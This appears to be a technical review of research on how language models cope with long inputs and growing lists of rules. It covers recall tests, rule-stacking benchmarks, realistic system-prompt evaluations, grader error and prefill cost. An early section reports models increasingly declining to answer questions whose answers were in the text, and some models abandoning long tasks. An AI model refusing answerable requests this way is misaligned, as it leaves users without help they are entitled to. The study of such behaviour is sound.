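The models in the 2025 studies have since been replaced. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested five newer ones in July 2026, using an invented encyclopedia of 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures. A program generated every entry from random tables, so no model could have seen the facts in training. Many entries resemble each other, which makes them easy to confuse. Eliav gave the models between 2K and 512K tokens of this text, with the same facts in each of four formats: markdown (headings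 and bullet points), plain lines, prose and tables.

Up to 64K, every model recalled 98% to 100% of the facts in every format. The differences appeared beyond that:

| Recall accuracy | Markdown | Plain | Prose | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 at 128K | 82% | 38% | 87% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 at 256K | 95% | 85% | 97% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 at 512K | 67% | 87% | 67% | 82% |

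Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed between 90% and 100% at both 256K and 512K. These lengths are nominal, and plain text takes the fewest tokens of the formats tested. Haiku scored 38% on a plain-text input of about 94,000 tokens by a standard count, but 87% on an input with tables of about 128,000, so the number of tokens can't explain the gap. Plain text isn't worse for every model, since it was Sonnet's best format at 512K. Each figure rests on 20 questions asked three times, so gaps of a few points mean little, but a gap of 48 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

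On simple recall, these models exceed the limits of 2024 models. All five held up at 64K, including two Qwen models that Eliav ran without a reasoning stage, and the two with million-token windows held up well beyond that. However, the questions use the same names as the entries, so this is the easy kind of retrieval that *NOLIMA* was designed to exclude. Eliav did not test the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which may well remain reliable at greater lengths.

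Eliav also asked questions with a false premise, for example whether a star is 500 thousand kilometers wide when the text gives 412. As the input grew, the models increasingly declined to answer:

| Share of refusals | 2K | 16K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% | 70% | 90% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 6% | 32% | 22% | 58% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 35% | 25% |
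| Qwen 27B | 1% | 0% | 13% | 36% | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 4% | 10% | 9% | 15% | – | – |

The models rarely accepted the false figure (8% of the time in the worst case). When Eliav asked about facts that the text didn't contain, no model invented one in 5,760 answers. Eliav acknowledges that a model that declined every question would match that record. Refusals also account for part of the recall losses. Three-quarters of Sonnet's wrong answers at 512K in markdown were statements that it had insufficient information.

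### From finding a fact to obeying a rule

In nearly all of these experiments, the question indicates which fact to find, whereas a user's message doesn't indicate which rule to follow, as noted in the first section. Haiku's results at 64K suggest how much this difference could matter. It answered correctly at least 98% of the time when asked for a fact, but declined 70% of the time when a user stated a wrong figure and it had to supply the right one. The second task is closer to following a rule, since the user doesn't ask for the information that the answer depends on. The two still differ, though, and the refusals might reflect training in caution more than trouble with the text.

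Missed rules are also harder to detect than missed facts. A model that can't find a fact often says so, and a developer can count those refusals. If an airline's assistant overlooks its rule on passport numbers, it still answers the customer, and nothing in the answer shows that it missed a rule.

Rules in a system prompt may survive a long conversation better than facts planted in an essay do, because developers train models to treat the system prompt as instructions and a marker shows where it begins. Du and colleagues' first experiment has the closest layout to that situation, with the evidence at the start, unrelated text after it and the question last. It found large losses in small models. The commercial models mostly lost little, but Du and colleagues tested them only with blank space as filler.

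The bigger mismatch is that these experiments mostly add text the model can ignore. That is a reasonable imitation of a growing conversation, but a system prompt grows because someone adds rules, and the model has to obey all of them. This makes it more like Paulsen's sums, where every line affects the answer, than a haystack test. Recall in Eliav's encyclopedia experiment was nearly perfect at 64K, but in the same paper's other experiment, almost no response obeyed every rule once the prompt held 80 short ones.

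## Experiments that add more instructions

Researchers test the effect of longer system prompts by adding rules while keeping the task the same. Eliav found near-total failure at 80 rules, which seems to conflict with another 2026 test in which GPT-5.5 followed 99% of 5,000 instructions.

Part of the difference comes from what the tests measure. Per-rule adherence is the share of rules that a response obeys, while perfect-response rate is the share of responses that obey every rule. A model that obeys 79 of 80 rules in every response has a per-rule adherence of nearly 99% and a perfect-response rate of zero.

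### Business reports with hundreds of required words

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, introduced a test called IFScale. The model writes a business report, and each instruction tells it to include one exact word, such as "accountability". The list grows from 10 words to 500, and a program counts how many of them appear. Jaroslawicz and colleagues ran 20 models five times at each list length. These are some of their results:

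| Share of words included | 10 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| o3 (high reasoning effort) | 100% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 99.6% | 94.8% | 72.9% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100% | 54.4% | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at 500 words. Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three patterns in how accuracy falls as the number of words grows. In threshold decay (Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3), accuracy stays near 100% up to 150 words or more and then drops. In linear decay (GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), it falls steadily. In exponential decay (Llama 4 Scout and Claude 3.5 Haiku), it drops sharply early on and levels off at around 7% to 15%.

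The exponential label is probably misleading. Multiplying Llama 4 Scout's percentages by the list lengths gives about 27 words of 50, 27 of 100, 23 of 250 and 34 of 500. Claude 3.5 Haiku included between 39 and 43 words at each of those lengths. Each model's count stayed roughly the same, so the percentages fell mainly because the lists grew. Haiku also took about as long to answer with 500 words on the list as with 10, which suggests that its reports stayed about the same length. Report length may have limited the counts as much as the models' ability to keep track of the list.

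Some stronger models also wrote reports that left little room for words not on the list. With 500 words on the list, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so about every third word had to come from the list, and its reports became less coherent. Most other models' reports stayed coherent.

When models missed a word, they usually left it out altogether instead of using a variant such as "accountable". They were more likely to miss words late in the list. This bias was strongest on lists of about 150 to 200 words and weakened on longer lists, where models missed words throughout. Putting the most important rules first may therefore help a little with a moderately long list, but less with a very long one.

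Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports a May 2026 rerun of the test. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI applications, first retested three of the original models: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The new curves had the same shape as the originals and were within 3 points of them on short lists and about 10 points at 500 words. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize built a vocabulary of 10,000 words and kept lengthening the list.

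DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words when the list reached about 750, and it missed nearly half of them at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half at 5,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well up to 5,000, and GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words up to that length, apart from one dip at 4,000. On longer lists, Gemini often used up its output budget on reasoning and returned little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and replied that a coherent report with so many terms would not fit within its response limits.

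The old models reproduced the old results, so the progress is real. But the GPT-5.5 figure comes from a small sample of only 92 calls across all list lengths. A model that includes 99% of the required words still omits 50 from a list of 5,000. Arize concludes that developers can now write very long instruction files and that the remaining problem is checking whether models follow them. Arize sells products for that purpose. It acknowledges that including named words is only a proxy for following instructions in general.

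### A short essay with up to 160 rules

Eliav asked the same five models as in the encyclopedia test to write short essays that each followed 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or forbade particular words. A program checked every rule, and each figure below comes from 160 essays.

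| Perfect-response rate | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 and 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

Changing the format of the rules did not prevent this. Eliav used the same four formats as in the encyclopedia test, and results for all four were at or near zero by 80 rules. Per-rule adherence differed little between markdown and plain text for most models, though Qwen 35B did better with plain text, by 4.8 points at 160 rules. Format had a larger effect on Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose adherence at 80 rules was 10.7 points lower with prose than with plain lines, and 15.0 points lower with a table. Many of the affected responses contained only a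 fragment of what looked like the model's internal rule-checking, with no essay.

Eliav also tried moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message. At 160 rules, this raised per-rule adherence by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B, lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and made no clear difference for Sonnet 5. Developers therefore can't assume that a model follows rules better when they are in the system prompt.

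### What compounding predicts

Perfect responses would become rarer even if extra rules did not make any single rule harder to follow. If a model obeys each rule with probability p, and its success on one rule doesn't affect its success on another, then

$$P(\text{all } N \text{ rules obeyed})=p^{N}$$

Sonnet 5 obeyed all ten rules in 93.8% of essays, which implies a p of 0.938^(1/10), or about 0.994. If p stayed the same, the perfect-response rate would be 0.938⁴ at 40 rules and 0.938⁸ at 80. The table compares these predictions with the results for two of the models:

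| Perfect-response rate | 20 rules | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, predicted | 88% | 77% | 60% |
| Sonnet 5, observed | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B, predicted | 35% | 12% | 1.4% |
| Qwen 27B, observed | 35% | 9% | 0.6% |

Compounding nearly fits Qwen 27B's results, but it falls far short of explaining Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5 wrote no perfect essay in 160 attempts at N = 80. Using a single p for every rule is a simplification, because the five fixed rules make up half of the rules at N = 10 and only about 6% at N = 80. But this change in the mix doesn't explain the gap. If every failure at ten rules came from the five rules about particular words, compounding would still predict 38% perfect essays at N = 80 (0.938¹⁵), where there are 75 such rules, 15 times as many. If every failure came from the five fixed rules, the prediction would be 94% at any length.

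The chance of obeying each rule must therefore have fallen as Eliav added others, but only slightly. A perfect-response rate of 23.8% at 40 rules corresponds to a p of about 0.965, three percentage points below the value at ten rules. In a long list, a drop in per-rule adherence small enough to look like noise can make most previously perfect responses imperfect.

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested the same law on older models, with up to ten non-conflicting rules for a piece of writing and up to six for a computer program. They first predicted how often a response would follow all ten rules by multiplying the success rates of the rules given alone. This prediction was off by 34 percentage points on average. When they instead multiplied each rule's success rate in the presence of nine others, the average error fell to 2 points. Failures on different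 rules are therefore close to independent, but each rule's success rate depends on how many other rules are present.

A developer therefore can't test rules one at a time and multiply the results. But the decline is regular enough to extrapolate to slightly more rules. A simple statistical model that used only the number of rules was fitted on prompts with up to nine rules. It predicted the perfect-response rate for ten rules to within 3 points on average.

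Harada and colleagues also found that an AI judge can hide the decline. With ten rules, a program found that 21% of the responses were perfect, while GPT-4o accepted 66% of the same kind of responses. A newer judge might do better, but a developer who relies on an AI judge should compare its results with exact checks where possible.

### Why a rule gets harder to follow among others

One style rule in Harada and colleagues' programming test limited the length of each line of code. Gemini 1.5 Pro obeyed it 99% of the time when it was the only rule and 20% of the time alongside five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 97% to 2%. Harada and colleagues don't explain the drop, but one of the other rules required the text of a software license, and its lines may well have exceeded the limit, which would have made the two rules hard to satisfy together.

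Something similar probably happened in Eliav's essays. Eliav checked the five fixed rules separately and found the same floor by the time there were 80 rules. With ten rules in all, Sonnet 5 had obeyed all five in at least 94% of essays. The most likely cause is the word-count range, because every required word takes up some of the allowed length. IFScale sets no such limit and never forbids a word, so its instructions are less likely to conflict.

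Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, looked directly for competing rules. They drew up to 20 rules at random from a pool of 22 and kept combinations that no response could satisfy. In one response to eight rules, GPT-5-mini followed a rule that required valid JSON (a strict data format), which made it impossible to obey four others, including rules requiring a markdown heading and all-lowercase text. As the number of rules rose from one to 20, per-rule adherence fell from about 96% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini.

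These figures overstate the models' weakness, because no response could obey all 20 rules. The JSON rule alone is incompatible with nine others, so a model that obeyed it in a set of 20 had to break at least seven. But Anand and Chattaraj also tested every pair of rules separately. They found that about 12% of the 216 pairs that a response could satisfy failed together significantly more often than the rules' individual rates predicted, though they note that the exact count depends on the statistical test.

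Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, disagrees that particular pairs of rules cause the failures. Vasileva gave 15 models between one and 12 rules from a pool of 36 types, excluding combinations that no text could satisfy. On average, the models followed a rule 72% of the time when it was the only one, and each added rule multiplied that rate by about 0.92, bringing it to 41% at eight rules. But the failures were nearly independent of each other, with an average correlation of 0.067 (0 means no relation, and 1 means that two rules always fail together). The pairs with the highest correlations mostly depended on the same feature of the text. For example, a wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that depends on the sentence count.

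The two papers' results are compatible because they handled conflicting instructions differently. Vasileva screened out incompatible combinations, so the remaining decline comes from handling more rules at once. Anand and Chattaraj kept the conflicts in because real prompts contain them. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) also identify growing tension between instructions as an important cause of the decline in sets of up to ten. A long system prompt written by several teams probably has both problems, and editing individual rules can fix only the conflicts.

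Rewriting the prompt or retrying the request helps only to a limited extent. Anand and Chattaraj had a model group the rules, merge overlaps and state which rule takes priority in a conflict. With eight to 20 rules, this raised per-rule adherence by 11 points for GPT-5-mini but made no reliable difference for Sonnet 4.6. Vasileva found that asking models to plan first did not raise the number of rules they could handle. Making five attempts at each prompt helped, but only about two-fifths as much as it would have if the failures were independent, because models tended to fail the same prompts each time.

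### The same models on both kinds of test

Eliav's models were mostly smaller or cheaper than Arize's, so one might suspect that the strongest models would have no trouble with mixed rules. Vasileva tested all four of the newer models that Arize names:

| Model | Required words included (Arize) | Number of mixed rules at which fewer than half the responses were perfect (Vasileva) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% of 5,000 | 7 |
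| Claude Opus 4.7 | About half of 5,000 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Nearly all, up to 5,000 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Just over half of 2,000 | 3 |

Some of the gap comes from the measure, since Arize counts words and Vasileva counts perfect responses. The gap is far too large to come from the choice of models. The kind of rule also matters. In Vasileva's test, models given only one rule avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time and wrote the right number of paragraphs every time. Across all prompts, those rates were 90% and 40%. Overall, adherence to rules about structure and order fell twice as fast as adherence to rules about words.

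An instruction to include a word is easy to follow because the model can put the word anywhere, and nothing it writes later can undo that. But the model can break a rule about the number of paragraphs or the length of sentences at any point up to the last line. Many rules in a real system prompt are like this, such as keeping a certain tone throughout, staying within a length limit, or never promising refunds. IFScale's results are therefore a poor guide to how many such rules a model can follow.

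Vasileva's thresholds are probably too pessimistic for ordinary prompts because some of the rules are puzzles, such as avoiding a given letter throughout or making each sentence longer than the one before. The output limit also affected the scores. With a higher limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro's threshold rose from three rules to five, and Claude Opus 4.7 moved from tenth place to second.

### The number of items against the length of the input

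Adding rules also makes a prompt longer, but length probably doesn't explain the declines above. Eighty short rules take up perhaps a thousand tokens, far less than the inputs from which these models retrieve facts almost perfectly. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) separated the effects of number and length more carefully, though with items to process instead of rules to follow.

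Chen and colleagues gave 16 models between 2 and 2,000 short items and asked for a total, such as the number of positive movie reviews. They used only items that every model had judged correctly when given that item alone. Success rates fell slowly up to about 100 items, then fell sharply. At 1,000 items, no model gave the right total more than 40% of the time. The researchers then padded each item with irrelevant sentences, raising the average length from about 136 tokens to 326. With the same number of items, success rates stayed about the same.

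Across all of Chen and colleagues' runs, success correlated at −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with input length. Among runs with the same number of items, length had almost no relation to success. The study did not test extremely long inputs, where length might matter more, and its padding was easy to recognize as irrelevant.

Small error rates compound here too, because a single mistake can make the total wrong. A model that judged each item correctly 99.9% of the time would get all 1,000 right in only 37% of runs. But rare, independent mistakes can't explain all the failures, because when Chen and colleagues asked for a judgment on each item, several models got dozens wrong in a typical failed run. The models seem to have become less reliable as the amount of work grew, much as they did when researchers added rules.

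If the same holds for system prompts, rewording 80 rules in half as many tokens would improve adherence little, but removing 20 of them could improve it a lot. However, nearly every rule in these tests applied to every response, whereas a rule on lost luggage in an airline's prompt matters only when a passenger has lost a bag. With 80 such rules, the model might have to work out which ones apply and then follow only a handful at a time.

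## Tests built from realistic system prompts

Many rules in a real system prompt apply only under certain conditions, allow exceptions or require the model to use a tool first. The keyword tests in the previous section don't include rules like these, so several groups have built tests from working products' prompts or close imitations of them. The best model scores 24% on one of these tests and 87% on another, largely because the tests have different criteria for success.

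### A refund rule with an exception

Suppose an airline's system prompt contains these instructions: "Refund any ticket cancelled at least 24 hours before departure. Basic fares get travel credit instead, unless the airline cancelled the flight. Look up the booking before promising anything." A customer with a basic fare cancels three days before departure and asks for a refund. The assistant replies that tickets cancelled more than 24 hours ahead qualify for a refund, and promises one within a week.

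| Check | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The reply mentions refunds and the 24-hour limit | Search the reply for the words | Pass |
| The reply offers what the rule allows | Compare the reply with the booking and the exception | Fail |
| The assistant looked up the booking first | Search the log of tool calls | Fail |

The keyword check passes a reply that breaks the rule twice. Checking only the remedy isn't enough either. If the airline had cancelled the flight, the same reply would have offered the right remedy by luck, but it would still have broken the rule by skipping the lookup.

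### Rules from working agents

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) collects the system prompts of 50 agents. Forty came from GitHub, including those of the coding tool Cursor and the general-purpose agent Manus, and ten came from industrial workflows. GPT-4o drafted about 20 user requests for each agent, and human annotators rewrote them. This produced 707 instructions, each combining a system prompt and a request. They average 1,723 words and 11.9 rules, and the longest has 15,630 words.

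A program checks simple rules, such as a required keyword, and GPT-4o checks rules that depend on meaning, such as tone. For some rules, GPT-4o finds the relevant passage and a program then checks it, for instance by counting its words. If a rule applies only under a condition that the request or response doesn't meet, the test leaves that rule out of the score.

Qi and colleagues tested 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier. These are the results for five of them:

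| Share obeyed | Unconditional rules | Conditional rules | Tool rules | All rules | Perfect responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.8% | 37.5% | 43.2% | 59.8% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 35.1% | 43.2% | 58.5% | 26.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 57.5% | 35.6% | 43.2% | 58.1% | 27.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.1% | 41.4% | 44.4% | 57.9% | 22.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.3% | 36.9% | 43.3% | 56.6% | 24.9% |

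The other ten models were DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B, GLM-Z1-32B, two Llama 3.1 models, two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, Mistral-7B and two academic models. None exceeded the best figures in the table's last two columns. Models did best on rules the prompt conveyed only through examples. All five models in the table followed these rules at least 69% of the time.

To find out why conditional rules are hard to follow, Qi and colleagues took the ones that four of the models had broken and removed the conditions, so that the rules always applied. More than 30% of the failures disappeared, so in those cases the model had probably misjudged whether the condition applied. In the rest, the model broke the rule even without a condition. Most tool errors involved using a forbidden tool or skipping a required one, like the lookup in the refund example. Models that reason before answering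 skipped required tools more often.

Newer scores come from other tests. *AgentIF-OneDay* (2026) scores whole everyday tasks, including whether the facts in the output are right. It is not an update of AGENTIF, despite its name. The best of four agents scored 0.645 out of 1, and *OneDayAgent* (2026) later reported 0.821 for a newer system.

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) is a closer successor. It tested 12 models on 60 coding tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules spread across the system prompt, tool descriptions, project files and other places that an agent reads. Per-rule adherence was 85.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, 83.1% for GPT-5.5 and 75.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the lowest score was 72.1%. The rules and tasks differ from AGENTIF's, so the gap between the two sets of scores doesn't measure progress. At 85.9% adherence, a model would break about two rules in a task where 15 apply.

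A model may also obey a rule only because it would have acted that way anyway. To identify such rules, Huang and colleagues reran tasks without them and checked the models' default behavior. Where they lacked that evidence, they labeled the rules by hand. Every model scored 3.6 to 7.4 points lower on rules that opposed its defaults than it did overall. About half of the verdicts concern these rules, so the gap between them and the other rules is about twice the gap between them and the overall score. Opus 4.7 obeyed 79% of the rules that opposed its defaults and, by this calculation, roughly 94% of the others. Developers mostly write rules to change what a model does, so the lower figure is more useful.

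### Adding conditional rules

When a system prompt contains many conditional rules, the model has to work out which ones apply as well as obey them. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the system prompt of a choose-your-own-adventure game. The researchers added between one and 20 if-then rules, each requiring the model to output specific text under a certain condition, and sent messages that met those conditions. The pass rates of all five models fell toward zero as the number of rules grew, although OpenAI's o3-mini performed comparatively well.

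The decline occurred without long inputs, hostile users or conflicting rules, so a long list of rules can cause failures even when only some of them apply at a time. If a model had to obey several rules to pass, part of the decline may still come from the compounding chance of breaking at least one.

Mu and colleagues gathered prompts from two public collections of custom assistants. The prompts contained an average of 5.1 rules that a response could clearly follow or break. That average probably understates the number of rules in large companies' prompts, because the researchers filtered out extremely long prompts.

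They also wrote 239 test messages for 14 system prompts based on real ones. In one test, a user asks a sales-email assistant to write to Apple's chief executive about cancelling a subscription, although its prompt limits it to sales. o3-mini passed 83.3% of these tests and GPT-4o passed 65.3%. Extra training on realistic system prompts raised the score of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 47.3% to 66.9%.

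Training can also make models worse at following system prompts. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on coding tasks without dedicated examples of following instructions. More than half of the tasks received no reward because the model broke a rule in the system prompt before its code was graded.

### Instructions that conflict

*SysBench* (Qin, Zhang et al., 2025) tests models on 500 system prompts, most of them adapted from real use, with five user messages written for each. About a fifth of the messages conflict with the system prompt, for example by asking for something it forbids. GPT-4o obeyed every relevant rule in 77.8% of its responses to compatible messages and 71.4% of those to conflicting ones. The gap was larger for Qwen2.5-72B, at 68.9% and 56.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo did equally well on both.

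A system prompt can also contain rules about its own rules, such as which one takes priority. About a quarter of AGENTIF's instructions include such rules. Models generally did worst when the rule told them to follow only one particular constraint, perhaps because the rule seemed to contradict the other constraints.

Huang and colleagues put contradictory instructions in different places and tested which ones nine models followed. The models tended to follow the system prompt, project files and user messages over tool descriptions. The trial used only four conflicts, but it suggests that the airline should put its lookup rule in the system prompt and not only in the booking tool's description.

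### Whether rules hold through a conversation

Qin and colleagues also measured how many conversations remained free of broken rules. For GPT-4o, the share fell from about 80% after one turn to about 30% after five. They describe this as instability, but compounding alone would produce a similar decline. The table compares the results with what each model's first-turn success rate would predict if it stayed the same:

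| Conversations with five perfect turns | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions, predicted | 29% | 25% | 15% |
| Unrelated questions, observed | 26% | 25% | 15% |
| Connected questions, predicted | 44% | 38% | 30% |
| Connected questions, observed | 34% | 28% | 16% |

These models were about as reliable in later turns as in the first when the questions were unrelated, but they did worse than predicted when each question built on earlier ones. Qin and colleagues suggest that this is because the connected conversations opened with easier questions. Earlier mistakes also contributed, since replacing a model's previous answers with correct ones improved its later answers, especially in connected conversations.

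*We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) tested the influence of earlier answers more directly. Its test, VerIFY, gives a model a rule such as "Respond in bullet points", followed by a ready-made conversation of up to 50 turns. The researchers edited the earlier answers so that they all followed the rule or all broke it. The four models tested were much more likely to follow the rule in their final answer when the earlier answers followed it. The two smaller models often followed the rule even when the conversation never stated it.

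In another version of the test, all the prepared answers followed the rule except one, five turns before the end. The table shows how often Gemma 2 27B followed the rule in its final answer. The reminder, about 30 tokens long, repeated the rule after each answer that broke it.

| Rules obeyed | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style rules | 84% | 9% | 2% |
| Style rules, with reminders | 86% | 90% | 88% |
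| Security and alignment rules | 65% | 55% | 58% |
| Security and alignment rules, with reminders | 73% | 67% | 67% |

Even the 50-turn conversations averaged fewer than 5,000 tokens, so compliance with style rules fell sharply at lengths well within the range where models can retrieve facts. The results are only indirect evidence about system prompts, because Robinette and colleagues put the rules in user messages and tested older models. The smaller Gemma 7B showed no overall decline with length. Reminders are easy to add, but the product first has to detect that an answer broke a rule.

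These failures may occur partly because the system prompt receives a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows. Qin and colleagues found that this share generally fell in three open models. Labeling the same text as a user message barely changed its share, so the system label itself seems to do little to prevent the decline. When Robinette and colleagues reserved 60% of the attention for the instruction, Gemma 2 27B's average score rose from 46% to 83%, but Gemma 7B's fell from 57% to 41%. Mu and colleagues tried a similar method on another model and saw little improvement.

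### Learning new rules from the prompt

A system prompt may also describe products, procedures or policies that the model never saw in training. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench to test how models handle such material. Experts wrote 500 long texts containing invented or little-known material, such as the laws of a fictional country or the manual for a new product, along with 1,899 tasks based on them. Without the texts, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of the tasks it attempted.

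With the texts, GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks, the best result among ten models, which averaged 17.2%. The scoring is strict because a response must meet every requirement of a task, and tasks have 16.6 requirements on average. A model that had an independent 92% chance of meeting each requirement would score about the same as GPT-5.1.

One task resembles the refund example. The text documents the software for a fleet of delivery drones, and the user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind and demands a command that skips the safety checks. No such command exists. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use one and offered an alternative plan, but the plan left out the required request for airspace clearance and didn't specify the drone or the destination. The response therefore met only two of the four requirements.

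### Longer prompts are also harder prompts

In AGENTIF, the share of perfect responses generally fell as instructions grew longer, and it was near zero for every model above 6,000 words (about 8,000 tokens). Qi and colleagues advise developers to avoid such long instructions and split the task into smaller ones. In CL-bench, most models solved 25% to 35% of tasks with texts of up to 4,000 tokens, but 5% to 10% of those with texts of more than 32,000 tokens. GPT-5.1 did best at that length, solving 16.2%.

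Neither result isolates the effect of length, because the long and short prompts describe different jobs. An agent with a 15,000-word prompt probably has more rules to follow and a more complicated task than one with a 500-word prompt.

AGENTIF's scores also suggest that its instructions vary widely in difficulty. o1-mini obeyed 59.8% of the rules. If its failures were independent, it would obey all of 12 rules about 0.2% of the time, or all of six rules about 5% of the time. It actually obeyed every rule in 26.9% of its responses, so its failures must be concentrated in some of the instructions, while others are short or easy enough to follow completely. A fairer test of length would add irrelevant background to one of the short prompts and score the same rules again.

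The same problem affects CL-bench's results on reasoning. With texts of up to 4,000 tokens, extra reasoning often made little difference, but it helped more of the models as the texts grew longer. Bansal and colleagues found the opposite in small models, where the benefit of reasoning faded with length. Their task stayed the same as the input grew, whereas CL-bench's longer texts may give a model more to work out, so the extra reasoning may be helping with that added difficulty and not with length itself. Across all lengths, extra reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score from 21.2% to 23.7% but did little for GPT-5.2.

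### Errors by the graders

Checking whether a model followed a realistic rule often requires judgment, so these tests rely heavily on AI graders. In Harness-IF, GPT-5.2 contributed to 86.8% of the verdicts. Mu and colleagues agreed with their grader on 94% of 134 responses, and human experts agreed with SysBench's grader on 94% of 100 responses.

The choice of grader can change the scores. When Qin and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-72B as SysBench's grader, GPT-4o's per-rule score rose from 87.1% to 90.2%. Qwen2.5-72B's score rose about twice as much, from 80.4% to 87.0%.

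Grading errors matter more when success is rare, because the grader has more failures to mistake for successes. Human annotators found CL-bench's grader right more than 90% of the time in a sample of 100 responses. If the grader misjudged 10% of good responses and 10% of bad ones, GPT-5.1's true success rate would be about 17%, rather than the measured 23.7%.

AGENTIF may also overstate some scores, because it uses GPT-4o as a judge, and GPT-4o accepted far too many responses in Harada and colleagues' experiment. AGENTIF reduces this risk by using programs to check the simplest rules, but GPT-4o would still have to judge whether a response follows a rule like the basic-fare exception.

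## Measurements of delay and cost as the prompt grows

A long system prompt adds delay and cost to every request, whether or not the model follows it. The added computation depends on a few of the model's dimensions, so a developer can estimate it before measuring anything.

### The work of prefill

During prefill, the model multiplies the numbers that represent each token by nearly all of its parameters, the values it learned in training. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with P parameters performs about 2PL operations on L tokens. Attention adds more. If d numbers represent each token, scoring every query against every key takes about 2L²d operations per layer, and averaging the values takes another 2L²d. The causal mask makes half of these unnecessary. For a model with m layers, the total is about

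$$2PL+2L^{2}dm$$

For a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token, a 20,000-token prompt makes the first term about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ operations and the attention term about 0.5 × 10¹⁵. The attention term equals the first when the prompt reaches P/(dm), or about 107,000 tokens.

The table converts operations to seconds by assuming eight chips that together sustain 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. A server twice as fast would halve the times.

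| Prompt length (tokens) | Operations | Share due to attention | Prefill time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.3 × 10¹⁵ | 2% | 0.1 s |
| 10,000 | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 9% | 0.5 s |
| 20,000 | 3.3 × 10¹⁵ | 16% | 1.0 s |
| 50,000 | 10.3 × 10¹⁵ | 32% | 3.2 s |
| 100,000 | 27.1 × 10¹⁵ | 48% | 8.5 s |
| 200,000 | 80.4 × 10¹⁵ | 65% | 25 s |

The delay grows roughly in proportion to prompt length up to about 20,000 tokens, but doubling the prompt from 100,000 to 200,000 tokens nearly triples the delay. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the part of the computation that grows in proportion to prompt length. Some replace part of their attention with mechanisms that need less computation, which reduces the part that grows with the square of the length.

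### Why a long prompt also slows the answer

A long prompt slows decoding too, because it enlarges the KV cache. Verma gives the cache's size per token as 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number, where the 2 covers keys and values. If the 70-billion-parameter model has eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each and stores each number in two bytes, the cache takes about 328 KB per token, or 6.6 GB for 20,000 tokens.

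At each step, the chips generate one token for every user in a batch. They read the parameters once for the whole batch, and they also read each user's cache. The parameters take up 140 GB at two bytes each. One user's 6.6 GB cache adds only 5% to that, but separate caches of that size for 32 users add 210 GB, so each step reads two and a half times as much data as the parameters alone.

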